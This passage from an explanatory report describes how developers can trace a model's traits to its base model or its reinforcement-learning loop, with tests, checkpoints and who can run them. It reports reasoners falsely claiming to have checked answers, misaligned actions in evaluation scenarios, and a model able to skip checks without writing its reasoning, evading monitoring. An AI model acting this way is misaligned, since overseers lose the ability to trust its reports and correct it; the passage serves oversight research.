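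Pretraining text and the model's own answers can then go into the same batch. In one run with a 124-million-parameter model, Song and colleagues introduced mid-training data during pretraining, then trained on web text, mid-training data and the model's own solutions together. Models trained in overlapping stages solved more reasoning puzzles than models trained in separate stages with the same compute.

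If this approach spreads, there may be no checkpoint that an overseer can test as the base model. Overseers could still read and filter the text that exists before training starts, but they would need to monitor what the model writes as it learns, because they can't inspect that text in advance. This applies even if the two kinds of data don't arrive in separate stages.

Overlapping stages might help preserve values, because a developer could keep showing the model documents about good conduct during mathematics training. Song and colleagues found that mixing the data can preserve broader abilities, but they did not test its effect on values.

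### Locating a trait's origin

A developer can find out where to intervene on a trait by testing the base model for it, tracking it through training, and repeating the learning loop on another base model. For example, if a reasoner produces false claims of having checked its answers, these tests can show whether it inherited the behavior from its base model or learned it in the loop.

Testing the base model requires suitable prompts, because it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as unfinished passages for the model to complete. Tice and colleagues asked each question in eight formats and reversed the order of the options in half of them, so that a preference for the first option wouldn't look like a value. The developer should also include the exact prompt that the loop uses, since that determines which character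 the model starts from.

The number of samples matters too, because finding no false claims of checking in 3,000 solutions would rule out only rates above about 1 in 1,000.

The developer should then run the same test on checkpoints from the loop, perhaps every ten steps, as Shao and colleagues did for safety. It helps to plot the log odds of a false claim as well as the percentage. If the odds grow by the same factor each round, the percentage hardly changes at first, but the log odds rise in a straight line from the start. Real training won't be this regular, but a steady early rise in the log odds is a reason to pause and investigate.

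Repeating the loop on a second base model, as in the crossed design, shows whether the change depends on the starting model. Another run with random rewards would show whether the reward caused the change or training on those prompts was enough.

| What the tests find | Where to intervene |
|---|---|
| The trait is in one base from the start and hardly changes; the other base never shows it | The first base's training text |
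| The trait appears or grows in both bases | The loop's rewards, tasks and prompts |
| The trait grows in only one base | Both, with a new test for every combination of base and loop |
| A good trait is in the base but fades during the loop | Protection during the loop, such as anchoring or a safety reward |

Even if researchers find where a trait appears, a correction there may not work in every context. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

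Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like their own tests. About 10,000 examples of good behaviour lowered the rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%. But training on scenarios like these did not reduce misbehaviour in a broader audit.

Training on a different dataset, in which Claude advised users facing an ethical dilemma, did as well on the original tests with only 3 million tokens, and did better in the audit. A developer should therefore keep some tests that look nothing like the corrective training, because a correction that works only on tests resembling that training makes the problem harder to detect without solving it.

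Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough to detect such failures. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model with this ability could skip a check without writing that it plans to. Anthropic's interpretability team is working on ways to monitor models' internal activity and trace unwanted behaviour to its causes.

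### Who can do each step

A company that pretrains its own models can carry out the whole procedure and act on any result. A developer who builds on someone else's open weights can test the base, save checkpoints, change the rewards and try a second base. But they can't redo pretraining and usually don't know what text went into it.

Continued training offers a partial way around this. Each of Tice's full training runs took about 20,000 GPU hours for roughly 550 billion tokens. At that rate, the extra billion tokens would take fewer than 40 GPU hours. Even with the added cost of writing the documents, a small company or a university laboratory could afford this. The main uncertainty is whether the benefit would persist through zero-RL, because Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

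Outsiders who can use only the finished model can find a trait but can't tell whether it came from the base model or the learning loop. For that, they need the base model and some checkpoints from the loop, which the Allen Institute publishes for Olmo 3 but most leading companies keep private.

The makers of open base models could also do some of this oversight for the developers who build on them. Maini and colleagues propose that every pretraining dataset come with a safety report card listing how much harmful content it contains and of what kinds. That wouldn't be enough by itself, because in their own results the model trained on the safest text was less safe than the one trained on ordinary text. Makers could add the base model's results on tests of refusal, honesty and deception, so that developers could compare them with their own results after the learning loop.
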